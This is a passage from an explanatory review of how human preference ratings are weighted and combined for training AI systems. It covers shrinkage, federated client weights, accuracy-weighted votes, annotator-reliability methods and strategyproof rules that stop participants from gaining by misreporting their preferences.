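The same reasoning applies to estimating one person's view. Somebody who gave a single noisy rating may be closer to the group's average than that rating suggests, so a good estimate combines the rating with the average. If the group's average is known, the best weight on the person's own mean rating is t² / (t² + s² / m(i)), and the remaining weight goes on the group's average. With t² = 0.11, the weight on the person's own mean is 10% if they gave one rating and 91% if they gave 91. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or borrowing strength, and it is standard in hierarchical and random-effects models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, connects these models with learning from annotators who differ.

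Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate how much pooling helps hospitals that each want to estimate an average for their own patients. In their example, the noise variance is 10 and the variance of the hospitals' true averages is 1. Three hospitals have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. Using only its own data, each small hospital has an expected squared error of 0.333, and the large one has 0.0333. If every hospital mixes its own estimate with the pooled one in the best proportion, the errors fall to 0.280 and 0.0326.

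Forcing everybody to use the pooled estimate is riskier. Pooling reduces errors from 2 to 1.3 for three hospitals with 5 samples each, but doubles them from 0.4 to 0.8 for three with 25 samples each. The hospitals with 25 samples already have enough data, and their patients differ.

If developers use shrinkage to estimate each person's view and then average the estimates equally, a prolific person can still have more influence than the others. The estimate for someone who gave few ratings comes mostly from the group average, and the prolific person contributed most to that average. If the group average uses the best weights, the equal average of the shrunken estimates exactly equals it. With t² = 0.11, the prolific tenth person's ratings therefore still have 50% of the influence, and each of the other nine people has 5.5%.

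Developers can reduce the tenth person's influence to 17% by shrinking towards an average that weights people equally. The error then rises from 0.050 to 0.077, which is still below the error of 0.090 with equal weights.

Shrinkage seems acceptable for predicting what a user who has rated little would like to read. It is harder to defend for voting on that user's behalf, because it pulls the estimated views of people with unusual opinions and few ratings towards everyone else's.

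### Weighting clients in federated learning

Federated learning involves the same choice. A server sends a model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages without seeing the data. The usual algorithm, FedAvg, weights each client by the size of its data set.

*FedVG* (2026) accepts that weighting clients by dataset size is reasonable when their data are alike, since more data usually produces a more reliable update, but notes that size may be a poor indicator of quality when the data differ. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that weighting hospitals by size can bias the shared model towards the largest ones.

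Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, compared the accuracy of image classifiers trained with equal client weights and with FedAvg. They divided two collections of labelled photographs unevenly among 20 simulated clients. Under FedAvg, the ten clients with the least data had 34% of the weight on CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects and animals, and 43% on a collection of pet photographs. Equal weights raised accuracy on a central test set by 0.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from about 57%, and by 1.37 points on the pet photographs, from about 81%. Equal weights did better in nine of ten runs on CIFAR-10 and in all ten on the pet photographs.

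The equal weights were a control in a study of UPGrad, an algorithm that adjusts the average to reduce conflict between clients' updates. They ignore this conflict, but they matched UPGrad's gain on CIFAR-10 and exceeded it on the pets dataset.

The pet result is the less reliable of the two. The training procedure left out about a fifth of the pet data, and UPGrad's gain shrank from 0.52 points to 0.07 when the researchers included those data. They didn't repeat the equal-weight test with the full data. The models were also small, and the researchers created the differences between clients artificially. Still, these results are evidence that equal weights don't have to reduce accuracy when clients differ.

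Equal client weights give each person one vote when each client is one person's phone, but not when clients represent different numbers of people. If one hospital has 100 patients and another has 10,000, equal client weights give each patient of the small hospital 100 times the influence of a patient of the large one. Georgia's unit votes similarly gave residents of small counties more influence.

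### Finding a fact

When people are trying to find a fact, the case for unequal weights is stronger, and it rests on their accuracy instead of their stakes or their number of ratings. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out the best weights. Suppose there are two options that are equally likely to be correct before anybody votes. The voters share the same goal and make errors independently, and voter i is right with probability p(i). The rule most likely to find the correct option gives voter i a weight of

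log(p(i) / (1 − p(i))).

This follows from multiplying odds. A vote for A by someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a vote by someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of the votes.

Take three voters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Under an equal majority vote, the group is right in two cases:

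- The best voter and at least one other are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756.
- The best voter is wrong and both others are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

Suppose three people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right gives weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best voter then outweighs the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time, nearly 11 percentage points above its accuracy with equal votes.

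Giving more accurate voters more weight can work better than either an equal vote or following one expert. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) recounts an example by Shapley and Grofman with two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. One expert alone is right 90% of the time, and an equal majority vote 87.7%. Giving each expert three times the weight of each other voter raises this to 92.7%, because the experts decide when they agree and the other three decide by majority when they don't. Weights based on log-odds would have a ratio of about 5.4 to 1, but they produce the same decisions, so rough weights are often good enough.

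If all voters are equally accurate, the formula gives them equal weights. Large groups also have less to gain from weighting. The equally weighted majority of 101 judgements about a treaty's date was right about 98% of the time, so weights could add at most two percentage points. But preference data sets rarely have more than a few judgements per comparison, and weights can matter a great deal in groups that small.

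### When reliability means agreement

Developers seldom know how accurate their annotators are. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines the case where they have to estimate it. Developers can ask annotators questions with known answers, but these cost money and don't exist for matters of taste. They can instead measure how often each annotator agrees with the others.

Agreement is a usable substitute when there is a fact to find and errors are independent. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives the formula for a judge who is right with probability q and assesses an expert who is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expert's apparent accuracy is

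q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

A judge who is right 60% of the time will see a 90% accurate expert as right 58% of the time and a 60% accurate expert as right 52% of the time. The gap between the experts shrinks from 30 points to 6, but their order is correct. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the figures become 42% and 48%, and the better expert looks worse.

When people want different things, agreement with the majority measures conformity. Suppose the ten people in the running example answer many questions. They all agree on half of them, and the same six outvote the same four on the rest. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the six are always right and the four are right half the time. The log-odds weight for 50% accuracy is zero, so the four lose their votes even though they answered every question honestly. If the groups disagreed on more than half the questions, the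 four would get negative weights, and each of their votes would count in favour of the option they rejected.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this problem on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote and four established methods of estimating competence remained accurate about the majority's view but became steadily less accurate about the minority's. The NUTMEG method estimates a separate correct label for each group, so it compares people only with others in their own group. It recovered both groups' views much better, and its estimates of individual competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes one correct label per item.

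NUTMEG requires each person's group membership as input, and it treats disagreement within a group as error. It therefore still treats a minority member's view as error when that person disagrees with the rest of the minority.

Tests with real annotators support the same conclusion. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, used two data sets in which earlier researchers had identified careless or dishonest annotators (19 of 123 in one, 40 of 207 in the other). They removed the people who scored lowest on three measures of reliability, including MACE, and compared the remaining labels with those of all the genuine annotators. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average, because the methods often removed honest dissenters.

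Many of the spammers escaped detection because they behaved much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with others, and so can score highly on a measure based on agreement.

### Learning reliability and rewards together

Several methods from 2026 estimate people's reliability while fitting the reward model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a number β for each person, between −1 and 1. The probability that this person prefers A to B becomes

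σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

A β of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 one who chooses at random, and −1 an "adversarial" one. The algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between estimating the scores from the current values of β and estimating β from the current scores. When two options have nearly equal scores, a comparison by an annotator with β = 0.5 affects those scores half as much as one by an annotator with β = 1.

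The researchers tested BoRaEM on questions with factual answers. In one data set, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements about which of two photographed people was older. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model 79.01%. On a smaller set of judgements about which text was harder to read, BoRaEM scored 69.59% and the ordinary model 68.04%. The gains are small, perhaps partly because the creators of the photograph data had already removed people who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the annotators, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped substantially and BoRaEM's dropped much less.

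For matters of taste, the same formula can't distinguish a sincere opponent from a saboteur. A person who wants exactly the opposite of the majority has scores of −r(A) and −r(B), which produce the same choices as a saboteur's β = −1, so the model reverses the opponent's votes too. A related limitation, noted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that such models give each person one level of reliability for every context. A nurse may be an excellent judge of medical answers but a poor judge of code.

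Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, RGPO, works as follows:

1. Assume that each pair of answers has a true verdict, which may be a tie, and estimate it from the labels.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives the true verdict, then use these figures to improve the verdicts. Repeat until the estimates settle.
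3. Drop the pairs whose estimated verdict is a tie.
4. Train on the rest, with more weight on pairs where reliable annotators agree.

They used two public data sets of judgements about helpfulness, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with GPT-4's. They tried three training methods on each data set with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. After a correction for answer length, RGPO raised the win rate by about 3 points or less in five of the six cases. It added 11.7 points in the sixth, but ordinary training had made the model worse than before in that case.

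These results show that RGPO can produce answers that a standard judge prefers, but not whether it serves the annotators it discounts. Some of its reliability scores are also doubtful. In MultiPref, the annotators with very low scores were mainly people who had labelled few pairs, so RGPO penalised them for a lack of data. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first label on every pair as one person's work, the second label as another's, and so on. RGPO still helped there, which suggests that part of the gain comes from dropping contested pairs rather than from finding reliable people. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with about 12% of each under an equal vote.

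### Noise or real disagreement

Dropping contested pairs makes sense if people disagree because they make mistakes, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes were a minor cause of disagreement in the same two data sets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly. Over 75% of the disagreements involved individual taste or an ambiguous request. Preferences about the amount of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes.

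The researchers assigned these causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with RGPO's assumption that each pair has one true verdict. An annotator who prefers short answers isn't less reliable than those who prefer longer ones.

Other work supports the view that much disagreement is real. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that project teams often achieve high agreement scores by removing dissenting people or labels, then mistake the resulting consensus for quality.

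But people also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that one PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs from PRISM and 36% of pairs from PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are.

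Repeated questions like these test reliability better than agreement with the majority does, because someone whose answers are consistent passes even if they disagree with the majority. Developers can also use the answers to estimate both quantities in the error formula, s² from the variation within each person's answers and t² from the remaining variation between people.

However, removing inconsistent people can change the combined judgment. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether models trained on the filtered data would be better.

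## Manipulation when people report numbers or rankings

Inconsistent participants misstate their views by accident, but people can also misstate them on purpose. Someone who knows how a system combines reports can look for the report that brings the result closest to what they want. Giving everyone equal weight doesn't prevent this, and some equal-weight rules reward it much more than others.

### Averages and medians

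Five people are deciding what percentage of a shared news feed should be local news. Their ideal figures are 15, 25, 30, 50 and 90. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 42. The person who wants 50 can report 90 instead, which moves the mean to 50.

The others can respond in the same way. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, the exaggeration stops only when everyone who wants more than the result reports 100 and everyone who wants less reports 0. The people who want 50 and 90 then report 100, the other three report 0, and the mean settles at 40. The reports then show only who wants more than 40 and who wants less.

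The median of the honest reports is 30. The person who wants 50 can't raise it, because any report above 30 leaves the median unchanged. A report below 30 would lower it, which this person likes even less. Likewise, people who want less than 30 can't lower the median and could only raise it, and the person who wants 30 already gets it. The only assumption, as in the tax-rate example, is that people prefer the nearer of two results on the same side of their ideal.

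With an even number of people, the protection against manipulation depends on how the rule handles the two middle reports. If one person wants 0, another wants 1 and the rule takes the midpoint, the first person can move the result from 0.5 to 0 by reporting −1. Adding one fixed vote restores the protection.

### Moulin's theorem

In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out all the strategyproof rules for choosing a number from people's reports. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem for rules that are anonymous and continuous, where continuous means that a small change in a report never makes the result jump. Such a rule for choosing a number between 0 and 100 is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n participants' reports and n + 1 fixed votes, called phantoms, which the designer sets in advance.

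With five participants there are six phantoms. The table shows what different choices do to the reports of 15, 25, 30, 50 and 90.

| Phantoms | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 15 | Returns the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 30 | Returns the ordinary median |
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40 | Pulls the median towards an even spread |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Ignores the participants |

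No participant can gain by lying under any of these rules, because a phantom acts like another person's vote. All four rules are also anonymous, including the one that ignores everybody. Pareto efficiency requires one phantom at 0 and one at 100, which excludes that rule. Those two phantoms cancel out, but the designer still places the other n − 1, so a rule can give people equal weight and still give the designer almost as many votes as all the participants together.

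Proportionality requires the phantoms to be evenly spaced. Suppose the ten people in the example are dividing a budget between two projects, and six want all of it for A while four want all of it for B. With 11 phantoms at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the median gives A 60%. In general, when k of n people want A to get nothing and the rest want it to get everything, the median is always a phantom, and proportionality requires it to equal the share of people who support A. This holds for every k, so it fixes every phantom's position. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result under weaker assumptions about what people want.

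Evenly spaced phantoms gave the news feed 40% local news, the same figure that the mean reached after everybody had exaggerated. The results match because, under strategic averaging, a result of 40 is stable if 40% of people want more and 60% want less, and evenly spaced phantoms select the same point. Participants therefore get the same result as under strategic averaging, without having to lie.

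However, the rule is proportional only when every participant wants to give each project either 100% or nothing. If half of the participants want to give a project 100% and the other half want to give it 50%, the mean is 75%, but the evenly spaced phantoms give 50%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) shows that no strategyproof rule for two projects can guarantee a gap from the mean smaller than 25 points.

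### Several features at once

When people report several features, the coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof for anyone who wants the result to be close to their own point. A lie about one feature can only leave that feature's median unchanged or move it away from the person's true value, and it doesn't affect the other features.

For two features, Kim and Roush (1984), in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, proved that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is a generalised median applied to each coordinate separately, possibly with phantoms, along some pair of axes. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, had reached a similar conclusion for any number of features, assuming that the rule follows unanimous reports and that people judge each feature separately. Their result doesn't automatically carry over to people who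 care only about distance because, as *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) explains, that is a narrower class of preferences, so the rule has fewer kinds of manipulation to withstand.

Kim and Roush found that with three or more features, strategyproofness of this kind also rules out Pareto efficiency. This happens in the earlier budget example, where three people each wanted everything for a different project and the coordinate-wise median funded none of them. Each person is at a distance of 1 from that result but only 0.82 from an equal three-way split, so all three would prefer the split. They could get it by all reporting one third for each project, so the coordinate-wise median, which prevents any one person from gaining by lying, doesn't prevent a group from doing so.

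Its protection also disappears if people care about how features combine. For example, someone might like long answers only when they are detailed. Brandt and colleagues recount a theorem by the economist Lin Zhou that every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if the possible results vary in two or more dimensions and people can have any continuous, convex preferences. Convex means roughly that a compromise between two results is never worse than both.

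### Lying to the geometric median

The geometric median is anonymous but doesn't treat features separately, so by Kim and Roush's theorem participants can manipulate it. The following example adds numbers to a simple case from El-Mhamdi and colleagues. One participant is at (0, 0), and another's ideal is (0, 2). A third is so far to the right that their pull always points right.

| Report of the participant who wants (0, 2) | Result | Distance from (0, 2) |
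|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0.58, 1) | 1.15 |
| (0, 3) | (0.87, 1.5) | 1.00 |

The three arrows again cancel only when they are a third of a turn apart, so the result stays on a line that rises from (0, 0) at 60°, whatever the manipulator reports within this range. An honest report does not put the result at the point on that line closest to (0, 2), but exaggerating by half does. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from lying as the distance after an honest report divided by the distance after the best lie. The ratio is 1.15 here.

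They also prove that this gain can be arbitrarily large. In the worst cases, the other participants' reports lie almost along a single line. Their combined pull strongly resists sideways movement of the result but hardly resists movement along the line. An honest participant whose ideal is off the line uses part of their pull sideways, where it has little effect. By reporting a point closer to the line, the participant can bring the result much nearer to their ideal. The gain is large only if that ideal is in a very particular place.

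For large electorates, there is a limit that depends on how other people's opinions are distributed. The argument has three steps:

1. The manipulator can move the result to any point where the others' combined pull has a strength of at most one, because the manipulator's own pull can balance it there.
2. With many other participants, these points approximately fill an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Its shape depends on a matrix H, the Hessian, which records how quickly the others' combined pull grows as the result moves away from their own geometric median in each direction.
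3. The manipulator's best result is the point of the ellipse nearest to their ideal. If the ellipse is a circle, honesty already achieves this. The flatter the ellipse, the further the honest result can be from the best one.

As the number of participants grows, the largest possible gain is, with probability approaching one, at most 1 + skew(H), apart from an error that becomes negligible. Here skew(H) is the largest value of

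|Hu| / (u · Hu) − 1

over all directions u of length one. It is zero if the others resist equally in every direction.

Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest, which is how many times greater the resistance is in the stiffest direction than in the weakest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the skew is between (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. For Λ = 4 the skew is between 0.25 and 3, so the guaranteed cap on the gain from misreporting is somewhere between 1.25-fold and fourfold.

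A short calculation shows that the lower figure is correct. If H is scaled so that its eigenvalues lie between 1 and 4, every eigenvalue h satisfies (h − 1)(4 − h) ≥ 0, or h² ≤ 5h − 4. Therefore |Hu|² ≤ 5a − 4, where a = u · Hu. The ratio |Hu| / a is then at most √(5a − 4) / a, which peaks at 1.25 when a = 1.6. The same steps work for any Λ, so the lower formula is exact in any number of dimensions. For Λ = 100, the limit is about a fivefold gain, not a hundredfold one.

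The theorem assumes that the other reports are independent random draws from a smooth distribution with a finite mean, which excludes coordinated campaigns. It also requires at least five features, because with fewer, the proof's estimates don't show that reports are spread out enough that none is likely to fall very close to the result, where that person's pull would change direction abruptly.

A large ratio also matters less than it seems. One person among a million can move the result only a tiny distance, so lying can greatly improve the ratio only for someone whose ideal is already very close to the result. Anyone further away can close only a negligible fraction of the gap. Manipulation is a practical concern mainly when many people with the same aim report the same lie.

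El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated a group of manipulators who shared one target. They drew 500,000 reports with two features from a normal distribution and added 5,000 manipulators, about 1% of the votes. The manipulators' gain from lying rose to roughly 15% when one feature varied up to 40 times as much as the other. Larger gains may be possible, because the researchers chose the target by a rule of thumb and searched only a grid for the best lie. Their theorem also requires more than two features, so it doesn't cover this simulation.

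### Polarised features

The calculation so far assumes that the manipulator cares equally about every feature. Suppose that Λ = 4 and that the weakly resisted direction is a polarised feature, meaning that people's reports on it are widely spread. Someone who cares twice as much about this feature as about the other can gain up to 2.1-fold by lying, compared with 1.25-fold if they cared about both equally, while someone who cares half as much about it gains nothing. The geometric median is therefore most vulnerable to manipulation when people care most about the features that divide them.

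The proposed remedy, the skewed geometric median, uses the rule's dependence on units. Developers stretch or shrink the features, compute the geometric median, and then reverse the scaling. Everyone still has one unit of force, but it is measured on the rescaled features. If the scaling is chosen well, it weakens everyone's pull on polarised features and strengthens it on the others, so people no longer gain by exaggerating about a polarised feature.

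In the large-electorate limit, a participant whose preferences stretch space by a matrix S gains nothing from lying if the Hessian of the skewed rule is proportional to S². (The theorem's text has the square root of S, but its formula and worked case require the square.) A single adjustment can therefore fully protect only against people who share the same priorities. Finding it is also difficult, because stretching the space moves the median and changes the Hessian. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable adjustment always exists.

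They also warn of a vicious cycle. A manipulator does best by reporting an opinion that is closer than their real one to the line along which other people disagree. If many people manipulate, the reports become more polarised than the opinions behind them, which increases the reward for reporting along that line. In the end the vote might ignore every feature except the most divisive one. This is an extrapolation from one person's best response, and neither the theorem nor the simulation tests it. But the two-group game with averaged scoring vectors also ended with both groups reporting views they didn't hold.

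### Dividing a budget truthfully

A budget's shares must also total 100%, a requirement that separate medians don't meet. The mean meets it but rewards exaggeration. Freeman and colleagues look for rules that avoid both problems. They assume that a person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the differences between each project's actual share and the person's ideal share for it.

Choosing the budget that minimizes total dissatisfaction is Pareto efficient and, with suitable tie-breaking, strategyproof. But if 100 people want everything for one project and 99 want everything for another, the first project gets the whole budget. Freeman and colleagues therefore also require a limited form of proportionality. When each person wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project's share of the budget must equal its share of supporters.

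They solve this by starting all phantoms at zero and raising them together until the medians for the separate projects add up to 100%. In the independent markets version, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. The table shows this for three people who want to split a budget 0–50–50, 50–50–0 and 90–0–10.

| Phantoms | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
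| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 130 |

The rule stops at the second row and returns 40–40–20.

Participants can't gain by lying, even though their reports now influence where the phantoms stop. The proof divides the effect of a lie into two stages. In the first, the phantoms stay fixed, and each project's median either stays where it is or moves away from the liar's ideal, by a combined distance of Y. In the second, the phantoms move until the total is 100% again. This shifts the medians by at most Y altogether, so even if every shift helps the liar, the shifts can only undo the harm from the first stage.

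Independent markets is proportional in the required sense but not efficient. If one person wants an 80–20–0 split and another wants 80–0–20, it returns 60–20–20, although both would prefer 80–10–10. Moving the phantoms differently can fix this case, but not every case. Brandt and colleagues prove that with more than two projects, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and proportional under this measure of dissatisfaction.

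Strategyproofness also depends on that measure. Someone might judge a budget by the project that falls furthest short, using the smallest ratio of actual to ideal share. For the person who wants 80–20–0, the result of 60–20–20 scores 60/80, or 75%. Reporting 82–18–0 instead changes the result to 62–18–20, which scores 77.5%. For preferences of this kind, Brandt and colleagues show that maximising the product of everyone's scores is efficient and proportional, and that even groups can't manipulate it. A designer who wants a strategyproof rule therefore has to know how people measure shortfalls.

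### The welfare cost of proportional budgets

*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much social welfare is lost by requiring proportionality. It measures a person's utility as the share of the budget spent as that person wants. For example, somebody who wants a 0–50–50 split and gets 40–40–20 has a utility of 60%.

Proportional rules lose the most total utility when one project has several supporters and many other projects have one supporter each. Suppose three of nine people want the whole budget to go to project A, and each of the other six wants it all to go to a different project. A proportional rule gives A a third of the budget and the other projects a ninth each, so total utility is 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 = 1.67. Giving A the whole budget would raise the total to 3, which is 1.8 times as much. For n people, this ratio can reach about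 n / (2√n − 1), or 5.3 for 100 people. For m projects, it is never more than (√m + 1) / 2.

With four projects, the second limit keeps the ratio to at most 1.5, which is reassuring for ordinary budgets. Many would also think the lower total worth accepting, because the higher one comes from giving three people everything and six people nothing.

Requiring truthfulness does not increase this worst-case loss, because Cembrano and colleagues' UtilProp rule is proportional and strategyproof and achieves the best possible ratio. Its phantoms rise one at a time, and their final positions are evenly spaced. In the three-person example, it returns 45–45–10 instead of 40–40–20, which raises average utility from 63% to 67%. It also returns 80–10–10 in the case where the independent markets mechanism was inefficient. No other proportional moving-phantom rule gives higher total utility on any set of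 reports. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) constructs strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom class, but none of them is proportional.

Cembrano and colleagues conclude that no neutral rule can combine strategyproofness with a stronger version of proportionality. This version gives each of the n participants control of 1/n of the budget and requires that nobody's money goes to a project that already receives more than that person wants. Suppose one person wants to split the budget 50–50–0 across three projects and another wants an equal split. Any neutral rule that meets this requirement chooses the equal split, which gives the first person a utility of 66.7%. If the first person instead reports about 42–29–29, the rule chooses that split, and their utility rises to 70.8%.

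### Combining rankings into a ranking

Some systems need a complete collective ranking, such as an order of charities for a donation. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) assumes that people prefer collective rankings that disagree with their own on fewer pairs of options. A rule is then strategyproof if no participant can, by reporting a false ranking, reduce the number of pairs on which the collective ranking disagrees with their true one.

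Equal treatment is a problem even when everybody reports honestly. An anonymous and neutral rule that always returns a single ranking exists only if the number of participants is not divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of options. The same strict condition applies to choosing a winner when Pareto efficiency is required. With three options, such a rule exists for 25 or 35 participants, but not for 27 or any even number.

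If designers give up neutrality, they can break ties with a default ranking. For three options, the agreement-maximising Kemeny rule is then strategyproof with a suitable tie-breaking order. With four options this can fail even for two people. Suppose their true rankings are C, B, D, A and D, A, B, C, and the rule breaks ties in favour of rankings close to A, B, C, D. The two people agree only that D is better than A, so every ranking that puts D above A is tied. If the rule chooses D, A, B, C, the first person disagrees with it on five of the six pairs. If this person instead reports C, B, A, D, the two reports disagree on every pair and all rankings are tied. The rule then chooses the default, A, B, C, D, which differs from the first person's true ranking on only four pairs.

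A computer search found an anonymous, strategyproof rule for two people and four options that respects every unanimous preference. But across the 576 possible pairs of rankings, it puts one option last 300 times and each of the others 92 times. Athanasoglou and colleagues suspect that no such rule exists for larger problems in general, but they haven't proved it.

If designers give up anonymity instead, they can use what the paper calls semi-dictator rules. The result is one person's ranking, except that the other participants decide the order of certain neighbouring pairs. With 14 options, they can decide at most five of the 91 pairs. For two people, these are the only neutral and strategyproof rules that respect unanimous preferences, so keeping neutrality means giving up almost all equality between participants.

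Counting disagreements is also a questionable model of what people want. It implies that somebody who ranks the options A, B, C is indifferent between B, A, C and A, C, B, since each reverses one pair. But if the system acts mainly on the top of the list, this person would prefer A, C, B, which keeps A first. If people may differ in how they compare rankings, a strategyproof rule has to withstand more kinds of manipulation. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite an earlier result by Bonkoungou that every neutral and strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship.

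## Manipulation when a model learns from comparisons

People who only compare pairs of answers can't exaggerate a number or submit a false ranking, but they can choose as someone with different preferences would. A model fitted to their choices then learns those preferences instead of their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage this can do and what must be given up to prevent it. The paper gives each participant a scoring vector and judges a policy by the participants' average utility.

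### How one participant can ruin the result

Suppose ten participants judge answers by three features: clarity, mentions of a certain brand, and exclamation marks. Nine care only about clarity and have the scoring vector (1, 0, 0). The tenth cares only about the brand and has the vector (0, 1, 0). The developers fit a vector to each person's comparisons and choose the answer with the highest total score.

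| Answer | Clarity | Brand | Exclamation marks | Total if everyone is honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 90.9 |

The tenth participant pretends to have the vector (0, 0, 9). B then wins, although nobody cares about exclamation marks. The liar gains 0.1 and each of the others loses 10. The liar has to exaggerate a feature that B has plenty of, so overstating the preference for the brand wouldn't have worked, since (0, 9, 0) gives B only 0.9.

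The tenth participant can tell this lie through comparisons by always choosing the answer with more exclamation marks. The Bradley–Terry model treats more consistent choices as a stronger preference. A weight of 9 means choosing the answer with one more exclamation mark over 99.9% of the time, while each of the other nine participants chooses an answer that is one unit clearer 73% of the time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind works on a method that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, which fits each participant separately and maximises average welfare. Even with unlimited data, one dishonest participant can reduce welfare from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero. However, their proof lets the liar report a vector much longer than anyone else's. If the developers rescaled every vector to length one, the lie would give B only 10.1 points against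 A's 90. Rescaling limits how much one person can add to an answer's score, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation, as the game between two groups showed.

Methods that protect the worst-off participant have a different weakness, which is that they reward people for seeming badly off. In another of the paper's examples, participant one has the vector (1, 0) and participant two has (0.5, 0.5). Answer A has the features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). A gives both people 0.5, while B gives them 0.75 and 0.375, so a max-min rule chooses A. If participant one pretends to have the vector (1, −1), A appears worth nothing to them. The rule then chooses B, which gives participant one 0.75.

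### The price of ruling out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of participants. With 100 participants, the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof turns training into an election:

1. Take an election with k voters, and treat each option as a possible answer with a feature of its own. A scoring vector can then give every answer any score.
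2. Give each voter a utility of 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost zero for the rest, in the order of their ranking.
3. Train on these voters with the strategyproof method and elect the answer it chooses. This procedure is a strategyproof voting rule.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule of this kind that doesn't use chance either has a dictator or lets at most two options ever win.
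5. If there is a dictator, suppose this person ranks X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The rule chooses X, which has a total utility of about 1. Y would have given about k.
6. If only two options can win, suppose that everybody ranks two other options at the top. The total utility is then close to zero.

For rules that use chance, the proof relies on an election in which k voters each have a different favourite but share a second choice. That second choice is worth almost 1 to each voter, or about k in total. Random dictatorship never chooses it and achieves a total of only about 1.

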